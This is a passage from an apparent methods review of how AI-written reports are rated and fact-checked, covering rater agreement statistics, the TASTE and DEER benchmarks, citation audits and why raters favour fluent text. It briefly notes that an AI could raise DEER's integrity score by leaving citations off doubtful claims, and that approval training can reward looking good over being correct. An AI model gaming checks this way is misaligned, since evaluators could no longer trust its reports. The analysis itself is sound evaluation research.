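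Han and colleagues asked AI systems to explain in one sentence what a speaker in a teacher interview meant, and had people rate 60 of the explanations from 1 to 5. The ICC for a single rater was 0.545 for how accurately the sentence captured the speaker's meaning, and 0.492 for both nuance and coherence. For the average of three raters, it was 0.782 for the first and 0.744 for the other two, as the formula predicts. A reader has to check which ICC a study reports, because the higher figures don't apply to someone who plans to use one rater.

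The study also used a version of the ICC that assumes the same three people rate every text, but four people took turns in groups of three. A text could therefore get a low average just because the most lenient rater didn't score it. A version that allows the raters to vary between texts would suit this design better.

The formula can show how many raters a study would need. In the diabetes-counselling study, a single clinician's rating of a chatbot answer had an ICC of only 0.154. Raising the ICC to 0.8 would take about 22 clinicians per answer, which is impractical for most studies. It may be better to improve the scale, or to compare only the averages of large groups of texts rather than rank individual ones.

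Agreement about research proposals is also modest. In *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), two experts scored 50 AI-written proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. The three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the two experts' scores. The paper describes this as comparable to the agreement between the experts, but an average of two scores contains less noise than one person's score, so it is easier to correlate with. A third expert as reliable as the first two should have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average, so the AI judges probably agreed with the experts slightly less than another expert would.

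The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that all raters are equally good and their errors are independent. Raters who have discussed a text may share errors, in which case adding more raters improves reliability less than the formula predicts.

### An alpha of 0.34 with 92% consensus

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) shows that two measures of agreement can differ widely. Seven medical specialists answered questions about 24 papers on whether a virus related to one in mice causes breast cancer in people, with three specialists reading each paper. They reached "consensus" on 310 of 336 answers to multiple-choice questions (92%), but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.34, which the paper describes as poor.

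This is partly because the study counted consensus whenever at least two of the three experts agreed. If one expert dissents, only one of the three possible pairs matches. At least a quarter of the answers had only one matching pair or none.

Raters can also easily meet a two-out-of-three rule by chance. The questions about criteria for cancer-causing microbes had four possible answers: the paper met the criterion, refuted it, left it uncertain or did not examine it. If three people picked among four answers at random, at least two of them would match 62.5% of the time. If each person still picked at random, but with an 80% chance of choosing the most common answer and an equal chance of choosing each of the others, at least two would match 93% of the time. That is slightly more often than the real experts did, though alpha for these random answers would be about zero.

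The researchers offer a different explanation, that with only three raters per question, a single unusual answer has a large effect on alpha. They also found that only 4 of the 336 answers included directly opposite conclusions, such as one expert holding that a finding supported the virus as a cause and another that it counted against it. Most disagreements were milder. If alpha was calculated for unordered categories, which treats "uncertain" and "not examined" as a complete mismatch, 0.34 may understate how well the experts understood each other.

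The study then used the share of matching pairs, which does not correct for chance. It would have been better to keep alpha as well and show how often the experts chose each answer. The experts probably agreed more than they would by chance, but much less than "92% consensus" suggests.

Raters can all agree too rarely for a comparison to be informative. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three annotators compared AI-written proposals with proposals derived from human papers, without knowing which was which. The AI proposals won about half the time, and all three annotators agreed on only 6.7% to 11.7% of the pairs, depending on the question. Annotators choosing "win", "tie" or "loss" at random would all agree 11% of the time. The paper concludes that the differences between the proposals are often subtle. But random ratings would also push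 the win rate towards 50%, so the result is weak evidence that the proposals were equally good.

### TASTE

Baig and colleagues built the TASTE benchmark to test whether AI systems can judge proposals for AI safety research. They needed pairs in which one proposal was better than the other. Because nobody had carried out the projects, they had to define "better" as preferred by experienced researchers.

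Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. The raters were ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each set of three proposals from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and gave their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores.

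The two pairs of researchers did not discuss the proposals with each other, so each pair's judgments could be checked against the other's. Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal. They left out ties, so random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
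|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The main result is that agreement rose from 53% for all preferences before discussion to 68% for strong-confidence preferences after it. Keeping only the strong-confidence preferences, without discussion, raised agreement to 59%, while discussion without this filter lowered it to 49%.

The 68% figure comes from 58 comparisons. Even if these were independent, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, and they aren't independent because the same proposals and researchers recur. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons, and that person's agreement with outsiders rose only from 59% to 62%. Agreement rose for all seven researchers who reported strong confidence after discussion, but the other six had at most eight comparisons each. The improvement may well be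 real, but its size is uncertain.

Baig and colleagues then required a gap of at least two points between the confident researcher's scores for the two proposals. For proposals on the same research question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83%, but left only 18 comparisons. They got more comparisons by also pairing proposals on different questions, where the same requirement raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

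These filters left 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final benchmark has 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. Outside researchers agreed with its labels 77% of the time on 85 of the pairs, and the other seven produced ties. When the team chose at random which surplus pairs to drop, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

For most of these pairs, the check was indirect. Often no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues used one outside score for each, sometimes from two different people. When the scorers differed, a lenient one could make the worse proposal look better. Baig and colleagues think this makes the 77% slightly too low.

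Baig and colleagues report 77% "accuracy" for experts and 60% for Fable 5, the best AI system they tested. Accuracy here means agreement with another researcher's preference, so an AI system that scored 100% could still favour projects that turn out badly.

### Whether discussion finds the truth or produces conformity

Raters who talk to each other nearly always agree more afterwards. Annotators for *A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* (2017) began with a kappa of 0.45 and reached 0.80 after discussing the cases they disagreed on, though agreement was also counted differently in the two stages. Raters of conceptual arguments in Cooper and colleagues' dataset also agreed more after discussion. One rater may have explained an error to another, or someone may just have given in to a confident colleague. Agreement among the raters who took part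 doesn't show which happened.

TASTE has a better test because it compares each researcher with people who weren't in the conversation. If one member of a pair simply gives in to the other, there is no obvious reason for the pair to agree more with outsiders. The rise to 68% is therefore some evidence that discussion improved the confident preferences. Averaging the original scores of a confident researcher and their partner gave only 57% agreement, so the benefit seems to come from the conversation and not just from combining two opinions. But researchers could change their confidence after talking, so the confident preferences before and after discussion don't cover exactly the same proposals. Discussion may have helped people recognise which of their opinions others would share.

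Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI system to sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A short conversation can correct such mistakes. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave or how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views on how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. Two people can settle these differences only if somebody has evidence or changes their priorities, so if they agree on a score without either, they have only compromised.

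The researchers didn't always compromise. In one discussion, one researcher preferred a simple first step and the other found it unoriginal. They explained their reasons but barely changed their rankings. A good protocol should let raters continue to disagree and keep their original scores on record, so that readers can see how much the discussion changed them.

Even agreement with outsiders does not show that a judgement is correct, because outsiders from the same field may share that field's assumptions. TASTE's researchers all came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. Showing that discussion makes people better at picking proposals would require carrying out some of the proposed projects.

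### What filtering discards

Filtering can make agreement look much higher than it is for ordinary texts. After discussion in TASTE, researchers were strongly confident in only 65 of 353 preferences between proposals on the same question, and only 19 of those had the required two-point gap. The filter therefore removed about 95% of these preferences. Those that remain involve proposals that at least one researcher found easy to separate.

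This is reasonable for testing an AI system, because a benchmark needs labels that other experts would accept, and close calls between similar proposals make poor test questions. But a funding panel must also decide close calls, which may be most of its work. The 49% figure for all preferences after discussion better indicates how often two researchers from this group would agree about an ordinary pair.

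The surviving labels may also reflect fewer people. One confident researcher supplied the labels for 110 of the 166 pairs, and for 38 of the final 92 after the cap. Four of the ten researchers supplied none. Their scores helped check other people's labels, but no AI system had to predict their own preferences.

A strict enough filter can guarantee agreement. One stage of *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) keeps a question only if every judge picks the labelled answer, so the judges agree on 100% of the questions that remain. In a later check, reviewers supported the labels in 170 of 172 judgments (98.8%), but the calculation left out responses without a clear preference. Unless readers know how many responses and questions the researchers removed, they can't tell whether the reviewers agreed about the whole task or only its easiest part.

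### When raters agree on the wrong quality

Suppose somebody now checks the facts in the four reports from the first table:

| Report | Average score | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.67 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 0 |

The raters rank the reports identically, with an ICC for ranking of 1.00, and put the least accurate report first. This could easily happen if Report 1 contained many precise figures and named studies, which make it look thorough but also give its author more chances to be wrong, while Report 4 made only a few vague claims, all of them true.

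The ratings in this example are reliable, but they lack measurement validity as ratings of accuracy. A score has measurement validity if it measures what people take it to measure. These scores might be excellent measures of how thorough the reports appear, because the raters' agreement doesn't show which quality they agree about.

Raters can also all receive the same flawed material. Caban discusses AI agents that researchers test on simulated customers, including simulations that misrepresent speakers of some English dialects. Raters who read the resulting conversations may agree perfectly about how the agent performed, but Caban points out that they are agreeing about a distorted signal, since they all saw the same unrealistic customers.

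The breast-cancer study includes two cases in which three experts may have agreed on the wrong answer. In each case, all three said a paper helped to meet a criterion for identifying a cancer-causing microbe, but an AI model disagreed (GPT-5 in one case, the smaller GPT-5 Nano in the other). The researchers judged the AI's reasoning valid and closer to the criterion's written definition than the experts' answer. AI raters can share errors too. Two Gemini models gave scores of 8 and 10 out of 10 for meeting the criteria to a paper that only compared changes in mouse populations with breast-cancer rates. The researchers attribute such scores partly to false reasoning about causes.

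In TASTE, Baig and colleagues had five AI systems judge which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The novelty judgments had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the preferences of the researchers who compared the proposals, while the importance judgments had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.23. The researchers may therefore have rewarded originality more than importance. This is far from proof, because the AI systems may just have been bad at judging importance.

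### A model of reliable but misleading scores

A simple model shows how much accuracy a reliable score can miss. Suppose that

score = accuracy + fluency + noise,

where the three parts are independent and have variances of 1, 3 and 1. Fluency is how easily the text reads, and it affects every rater in the same way. The numbers are invented, and they describe raters who respond more to fluency than to accuracy.

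The total variance is 5. Accuracy and fluency both belong to the text, so together they account for 4 of the 5, and the reliability of a single rater is 4/5, or 0.8. By most standards that is good. But the correlation between the score and accuracy is

1 / √5 = 0.45.

Averaging k raters divides the variance of the noise by k and leaves fluency alone. The correlation with accuracy becomes 1 / √(4 + 1/k), and the reliability rises as Spearman-Brown predicts:

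| Raters | Reliability | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The correlation between the average score and accuracy can't exceed 0.5, however many raters a study hires. Suppose a reader uses the average score to guess which of two reports is more accurate, and each part of the score follows a normal distribution. The reader would guess correctly 65% of the time with one rater and 67% with an unlimited number. Adding raters would make the study look much more rigorous but barely improve the reader's guesses.

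In models like this one, the correlation between a score and any quality of the text can't be higher than the square root of the score's reliability. Very noisy ratings therefore can't track accuracy well. But high reliability doesn't ensure that ratings track accuracy. With a reliability of 0.8, the correlation can be as high as 0.89, but it can also be zero or negative.

The result also depends on the assumption that accuracy and fluency are independent. If fluent reports tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.5, the average of many raters would have a correlation of 0.78 with accuracy. If fluent reports tended to be slightly less accurate, with a correlation of −0.3, the average's correlation with accuracy would be only 0.28. The reliability of one rater would still be 0.85 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so a researcher who knew only the reliability could not tell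 which case applied without counting the errors in the reports.

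## How factual accuracy is checked and reported beside ratings

To count a text's errors, researchers have to define "claim" and "error" and decide how many claims to check.

### Claims and errors

A checkable claim is a statement that evidence outside the text could show to be true or false, such as "Grades rose at schools with a later start". Statements that only describe the text, such as "The next section covers buses", and value judgements, such as "Sleep matters more than sport", are not checkable claims.

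The errors in the following table come from invented reports on school start times.

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The report claims that no school nearby has tried a later start, but two have | Search beyond the report's own sources |
| Invented source | The report cites an article that doesn't exist | Look up the title and authors |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | The report cites a study of sleep for a claim about grades | Read the source |
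| Wrong number | The report gives a gain of 0.3 points instead of 0.03 | Compare the figure with the source |
| Overstated finding | A study found a link in one city, and the report concludes that later starts raise grades everywhere | Compare the wording, especially the qualifiers |
| Misleading omission | The report cites one study that found a gain and leaves out three larger ones that didn't | Search for evidence that the report doesn't mention |

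Checkers can easily miss that a cited source doesn't support the claim. *Nomad* (2026) gives the example of a report that cites a source for 15% revenue growth when the source describes 15% growth in users. Because the source is real and contains the number, a hurried checker who searches the page for "15%" would pass the claim.

A source can support a claim and still be wrong. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and that checking citations misses claims without them. A careful checker therefore records separately whether the source supports the claim and whether the claim is true.

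Omissions are the hardest errors to find, because every sentence in the text may be true. *Beyond Precision* (2026) notes that most earlier methods verify the claims a text makes but miss important facts it leaves out. To find omissions, a checker needs a list of what a good answer should contain. *MAD-Fact* (2025) builds such a list from the answers of several AI models and gives more weight to facts that more of the models mention. A decisive fact that most models leave out would get very little weight.

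### A check from start to finish

The first step is to split the text into claims. "Students at the 12 schools slept 40 minutes longer and gained 0.3 points" contains three: the number of schools, the extra sleep and the higher grades. If only the claim about grades is wrong, the error rate is one in three. But Huang and colleagues judge whole sentences, and count a sentence as wrong if any part of it is wrong. Two studies can therefore report very different error rates for the same text.

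Long reports have too many claims to check them all, so checkers choose a sample. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate. A sample of the most important or doubtful claims finds more of the serious errors, but its error rate doesn't represent the whole text. It makes sense to check every decisive claim, draw a random sample from the rest, and report the two results separately.

For each claim, the checkers then open the cited source and copy the relevant passage. If the report cites nothing, they search for evidence themselves. When a link is dead or the article is behind a paywall, they should record that they couldn't check the claim, not that it is false.

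Two people judge each claim without seeing each other's answers. Huang and colleagues use three labels: supported, inconclusive and contradictory. The inconclusive label matters because checkers often find relevant evidence that is too weak to settle the question.

Someone also has to grade how serious each error is. Errors in decisive claims are the most serious. An error in any other claim is major if it would weaken the conclusion and minor otherwise. It is better to grade seriousness before anyone knows which claims are false, because a checker who has spent an hour exposing an error may exaggerate its importance.

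Finally, the two checkers compare labels and discuss any differences, and a third person can decide the cases they don't resolve. If a disagreement is about the facts themselves rather than what the text says, "disputed" is an appropriate final label.

### DEER

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for AI-written reports that scores quality and checks claims separately. Experts adapted its 50 tasks, which span 13 subjects, from very difficult exam questions. An AI judge, GPT-5.2, uses expert notes on what each report must contain to score it on 101 rubric items. These items cover five dimensions of quality, including structural coherence and analytical soundness. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then extracts the report's claims and compares them with its sources. The findings determine the scores for two more dimensions, information integrity and information sufficiency.

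Many sentences have no citation of their own but rely on an earlier one. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a report cites a source for solar cells with efficiencies above 45%, then explains that the increase comes from layering different materials. The system traces the second claim back to the first and checks it against the same source. Only 62.5% of the verifiable claims in the evaluated reports had their own citation, and tracing raised the share the system could check to about 91%.

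The same example includes a claim, with no source anywhere, that the panels would withstand a Category 4 hurricane. DEER classifies the claim as needing evidence but having none, and doesn't check whether it is true. The claim lowers the sufficiency score but not the share of claims that the sources support, which is part of the integrity score. An AI system could therefore protect its integrity score by leaving citations off its most doubtful claims.

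These are some of the results, on a scale that runs up to 10:

| System | Structural coherence | Analytical soundness | Information integrity | Mean of all seven dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, without web search | 7.20 | 6.21 | 2.11 | 5.89 |
| GPT-5.2, with web search | 7.13 | 6.05 | 5.57 | 6.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, deep research | 5.89 | 5.31 | 5.96 | 5.98 |
| OpenAI deep research | 6.49 | 5.33 | 6.97 | 6.50 |

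The integrity score measures sourcing more than truth, so a score of 2.11 doesn't mean that most of the claims were false. The score depends partly on whether the links open, how reliable the sources are and how evenly the citations are spread among them, and a model without web search has to cite pages from memory.

To test the claim checker, two people with relevant expertise judged 100 randomly chosen claims. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.80 before they settled their differences by discussion. They found that the sources supported 82 claims and didn't support 5. The other 13 presumably had sources that nobody could open.

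Han and colleagues chose a version of the automated checker that was 77% accurate on these claims. Answering "supported" every time would have been right on 82 of the 87 clear cases (94%), but would never catch an error. If the 77% refers to the same 87 claims, the checker made 20 mistakes. Only five of those claims were unsupported, so it must have rejected at least 15 of the 82 claims that the people accepted (18%). Its error counts would then make reports look less accurate than they are.

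The test included so few unsupported claims that it could hardly show how well the checker finds errors. Han and colleagues therefore made more by reversing the meaning of supported claims or changing their numbers. The checker was 88.5% accurate on this larger set, but a reversed claim may be easier to catch than a subtle overstatement.

Han and colleagues also compared the quality scores with those of human experts, two for each of 45 reports. The scores from five AI judges had an average correlation of 0.73 with the experts' mean score, while the two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.81 with each other. These figures are rough because each is an average across 15 tasks, and the correlation for each task covered only three reports.

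### DeepTRACE

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to public AI search and research tools. The audit splits each answer into statements and downloads the text of every source the tool lists. It then fills in two tables, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other which sources support it. An AI judge completes the second table by comparing every statement with every source.

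The following invented answer about school start times combines the two tables. An empty cell means that the source is neither cited nor supportive.

| Statement | Sleep study | Grades study | District survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students sleep longer after a later start | Cited, supports | Supports | Supports |
| Grades rise by 0.3 points | | Cited, doesn't support | |
| Most parents favour the change | | | Cited, supports |
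| New bus routes would cost $150,000 | Cited, doesn't support | | Supports |

Two of the answer's four citations support their statements, so its citation accuracy is 50%. The answer cites two of the five cases of support in the table, so its citation thoroughness is 40%. One statement in four (25%) has no support from any source.

The claims about grades and buses both have bad citations. The author can fix the bus claim by citing the survey instead, but no source in the list supports the claim about grades, so the author would have to find new evidence for it or change it.

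The results below are from 27 August 2025, and these tools have changed a lot since then.

| Tool | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |

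Some of these figures are doubtful. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table but 40.3% in its text. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or about six citations per answer. At 58% accuracy, three or four of those should support the statements they are attached to. But only about seven statements per answer counted as relevant to the question, and if 97.5% of those were unsupported, fewer than one per answer had support. The 58% and 97.5% figures could both be right if most of the accurate citations were on irrelevant statements, but the AI judge's instructions were to treat nearly every sentence with a citation as relevant.

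To check the AI judge's answers for the table of support, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had two people assess 100 pairs of statements and sources. The judge's answers had a correlation of 0.62 with theirs. If the source supported the statement in half the pairs, and the judge erred equally in both directions, it would have agreed with them on 81% of pairs.

The audit checks whether the listed sources support each statement in an answer, not whether the statement is true. A false statement counts as supported if it repeats a claim from a listed web page, and a true statement counts as unsupported if the tool lists no source for it. About 15% of the links couldn't be read, so a statement whose only support was behind a paywall may also have counted as unsupported.

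DeepTRACE includes a test for one kind of omission. It counts an answer to a debated question as one-sided unless the answer contains statements both for and against the view implied in the question. GPT-5 deep research gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of these questions. For example, it mostly argued for banning bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and mostly argued against a ban when asked why it shouldn't be. Both answers could pass a check of their individual claims.

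### How many claims to check

The school report has four errors in 20 checkable claims, an error rate of 20%. That rate is exact if those 20 are all the claims in the report. If they are a random sample from a longer report, the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% range of about 8% to 42% for the true rate. A sample this small can't distinguish a fairly careful report from one in which two claims in five are wrong.

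A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that 14% of a report's claims are false. The chance that 20 random claims are all true is

0.86²⁰ = 0.05.

A checker who finds no errors in 20 claims can't confidently rule out an error rate near 14%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 claims with no errors.

Han and colleagues' evaluators extracted 728 claims from two reports, an average of 364 per report. If one of 364 claims is decisive and false, a random sample of 20 has only a 5.5% chance of including it. Reviewers should therefore check every decisive claim rather than rely on the sample to include it.

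These calculations treat errors as independent, but errors often come in groups. A misreading of one study, for example, may be repeated in six sentences of a report. A checker therefore learns more about the whole report from 20 claims based on 20 sources than from 20 claims based on one source.

### When one claim decides the conclusion

A low error rate is less reassuring when a conclusion depends on many premises at once. Suppose an argument needs ten independent premises, each 95% likely to be true. The chance that all ten are true is

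0.95¹⁰ = 0.60.

If an argument uses ten premises, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the expected error rate is 5%, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one premise is false. For all ten to be true with 95% probability, each would have to be about 99.5% likely. The risk is smaller if the premises are separate reasons for the same conclusion, because the conclusion can then hold even if one is false.

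Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much one important error changes an ordinary accuracy score. They collected AI answers to 6,733 questions, then had an AI model alter or remove the most important piece of information in each answer. For example, in the answer to a question about Geronimo's tribe, the model changed the text to say he was a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache and left the rest of the paragraph about his life the same.

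The score, the share of claims that trusted sources support, fell by only about 5% to 7% when the key fact was wrong. It hardly changed when the key fact was missing, because every remaining claim was still true. Someone comparing these scores would conclude that the answers were about equally good, although the altered ones failed to answer the question.

Wanner and colleagues propose a pass-or-fail test to go with the score. An AI model labels some claims as vital to the question, without considering whether they are correct, and an answer fails if any vital claim lacks support. The school report fails because its figure of 0.3 points is a vital claim without support.

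The test depends on a strict definition of "vital". For open-ended questions, the AI model labeled an average of 11 of the 29 claims in each unaltered answer as vital. If each of those 11 claims had a 95% chance of being right, 43% of answers would fail, some because of details that no reader would act on. A claim should probably count as vital only if the checker can say how the conclusion would change without it.

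### Combining quality and accuracy

The simplest way to report the results is a single average. Suppose a report gets a 5 for structure, consistency, validity and sophistication, but a 1 for accuracy. Its average is

(5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 5 = 4.2.

A report rated 5 on four qualities and 1 on accuracy averages 4.2, which is higher than the 4.0 average of a report rated 4 on all five. Giving accuracy more weight helps, but accuracy would have to count as much as the other four qualities combined to lower the first report's average to 3.

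DEER's averages have the same problem. GPT-5.2 without web search and Claude Opus 4.5 with deep research have nearly the same mean, 5.89 and 5.98, but their integrity scores are 2.11 and 5.96. A reader who sees only the means would think the two systems perform similarly.

An average accuracy score can also hide how many claims are fully supported. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each claim-source pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. A report with ten partly supported claims averages 0, and so does one with five fully supported claims and five unsupported ones. The study therefore also measures the share of claims with full support, which is 0% for the first report and 50% for the second.

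Separate scores avoid this and let readers decide what matters to them. A teacher looking for examples of clear reasoning may not mind a wrong date, while a school board needs the reported effect on grades to be correct. A useful entry for the school report would list the four quality scores and say that checkers examined 20 claims and found four errors, one of them decisive. Readers who want a ranking still have to combine the scores, and may just average them.

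The third option is to set a minimum standard of accuracy and compare quality only among the reports that meet it. Lee and colleagues' integrity check works this way. A paper that fails any one item fails the whole check. In DEER, any minimum integrity score between 2.4 and 5.0 would exclude all eight systems without web search and none of the others.

Minimum standards are unreliable when the sample is small. If the rule allows at most one error in 20 sampled claims, a report with a true error rate of 5% fails 26% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% passes 39% of the time. For most purposes, a better rule is to fail a report for any false decisive claim and to publish the rate of smaller errors with an uncertainty interval instead of setting a cut-off.

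### Costs, disputed facts and unreliable checkers

The usual objection to fact-checking is that it takes too long. Huang and colleagues note that a single difficult claim can take hours to verify and that a report may contain hundreds. Most studies therefore can't realistically check every claim, but they can often check the decisive ones, which takes about five minutes for the school report.

*CompareDR* lets its AI judge request one narrow fact check per criterion, normally only if the answer could change the score. This also limits the work, but the judge must first identify a claim as doubtful, so a reported gain of 0.3 points will go unchecked if it seems plausible.

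A second objection is that experts disagree about some facts. Checkers can account for this by reporting the error rate as a range. If 4 of 20 claims are wrong and another 2 are disputed, the error rate is between 20% and 30%. A text that presents a disputed finding as settled also overstates the evidence, whichever side turns out to be right.

The more serious objection is that checkers make mistakes. Huang and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists claims to check and hid some with known answers among them. The specialists worked on reports in their own fields, chose the reports they felt most confident about, and knew that there were hidden tests, but they judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four fifths of those claims contained a planted error, so the specialists missed between 24% and 49% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the true claims they judged correctly.

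Specialists did much better with help from AI systems. When an AI system's verdict differed from the recorded label, the system had to present evidence, and a specialist decided which was better supported. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Specialists reviewed only these disagreements, so any mistake shared by the AI system and the existing label stayed in the data.

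Automated checking costs very little (DEER's checker needs about $0.95 per 1,000 claims), but its mistakes can distort the error rate. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 18% of true ones. A report in which 5% of the claims are false would have

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.18 = 0.216,

or about 22% of its claims flagged. A report with 20% false claims would have 32% flagged. The second report has four times as many errors, but it looks only one and a half times as bad.

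Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the checker errs:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

For the first report, this gives (0.216 − 0.18) / (0.90 − 0.18), or 5%. To estimate the two rates, people have to recheck a random sample of the claims the checker flagged and another of the claims it passed. Rechecking only the flagged claims would reveal the false alarms but none of the missed errors.

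## Why raters give high scores to texts with errors

Huang and colleagues' specialists missed planted errors even though checking claims was their whole task. Raters who only score a text have even less reason to notice a false figure. Researchers have offered five main explanations for why texts with errors get high scores. Several can be true at once, but they call for different remedies, so they are worth testing separately.

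| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent or confident text feels truer | Raters miss more errors when the same claims are easier to read or sound more certain | Rewording changes how much raters like a text but not which errors they find |
| One good impression spreads to other scores (the halo effect) | Improving one quality raises the scores for unrelated qualities | Raters who admire the writing still judge the facts separately |
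| Raters don't have time to check | Raters find more errors when they have longer | Raters with plenty of time miss just as many |
| Raters' expertise is narrower than the text | Raters mostly miss errors outside their speciality | Specialists miss just as many errors in their own subject |
| Training on approval teaches AI systems what reviewers reward | Approval rises faster than correctness during training | Approval and correctness rise together |

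### Fluent and confident text

The best way to test whether fluency affects belief is to change how easy a claim is to read without changing the claim itself. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easily readable statements true slightly more often. Most of them probably did not know where Osorno is, though, whereas a rater who knows the subject can use that knowledge to judge a claim.

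A 1973 study by Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly suggests that educated audiences can also be impressed by empty content. They coached an actor to lecture on game theory in medical education with warmth and humour, using contradictions, invented words and irrelevant remarks, and introduced him as "Dr Myron L. Fox". Eleven psychiatrists, psychologists and social-work educators heard the lecture live. Another 11 mental health professionals and 33 educators and administrators watched a recording. All three groups gave more favourable than unfavourable answers on a questionnaire, and one person claimed to have read Dr Fox's publications.

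Critics pointed out that the study had no comparison lecture, so nobody could tell how much the lively delivery had added. In later experiments, researchers filmed an actor giving lectures with more or less content, in a lively or a flat style. Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry reviewed these experiments in 1982 and found that a lively style raised students' ratings much more than their test scores, while more content raised their test scores much more than their ratings.

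The original questionnaire also had no item on whether people had learned anything. Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to new audiences in 2014, and viewers again liked the lecture but mostly said they hadn't learned from it. So Dr Fox's first audience may have been less fooled than the story suggests. A rater who enjoys a report might likewise admit doubts about its facts if asked directly.

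*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether the tone of AI-written answers affects how many factual errors people find in them. The researchers gave AI systems hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively, then paid online workers to mark factual errors. They also checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors. The workers found too few errors overall, and they missed more in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious answers.

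The workers reported about the same rate of factual errors in answers with difficult vocabulary as in simple ones. Difficult vocabulary therefore didn't seem to protect an answer from criticism the way a confident tone seemed to.

However, the hidden instructions that made answers cautious also tended to make them shorter, with fewer claims, so the study did not isolate the effect of tone. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. The raters were not experts, and the AI systems are now several generations old.

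### One impression spreading to other scores

Another experiment by Hosking and colleagues tested whether a flaw in one respect lowers an answer's scores in others. The workers sometimes saw an answer that an AI system had written for a different request, such as a description of the wrong product. Such an answer deserves a low score for relevance, but it is no more likely than any other to contain false statements or contradict itself. The workers still marked it down for both. The researchers suspect that people form an overall opinion first and then judge each kind of error in light of it.

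Alternatively, some workers may have misunderstood the instruction to judge facts without regard to the request. A worker who saw a description of a kettle under a request about a lamp may have thought it was false because it wasn't true of the lamp. But this wouldn't as easily explain why workers also found more contradictions within the answer.

Overall scores can also hide factual errors that raters notice. A separate group of workers rated the same answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while a factual error lowered it much less. A serious error in a report can therefore lower its score only a little.

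In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate anonymised AI answers to interdisciplinary tasks over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and other criteria, as the halo effect predicts. But overlapping definitions can also cause this confusion, and better definitions might fix that without removing any halo effect.

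Tärning, Tjøstheim and Wallin (2025), in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, found a narrower effect among Swedish computer science students. They let 118 first-year students choose whether to write a short report alone, revise their own draft with AI, or have AI write the report and then approve it. Other students rated the reports without knowing how each was written. AI-drafted reports got higher ratings specifically for how well written they were. Ratings of the author's knowledge and trustworthiness did not show a similar advantage, which suggests that good writing did not strongly influence the other ratings.

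The students who had AI draft their reports got final grades 0.25 points lower on average than those who wrote alone, but the plausible range ran from 0.87 lower to 0.35 higher, so there was no clear difference. Grades also measure what a student learned, and nobody counted the errors in the reports. The students chose their own method, so those who used AI may have differed from the others before they began.

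### Limited time and narrow expertise

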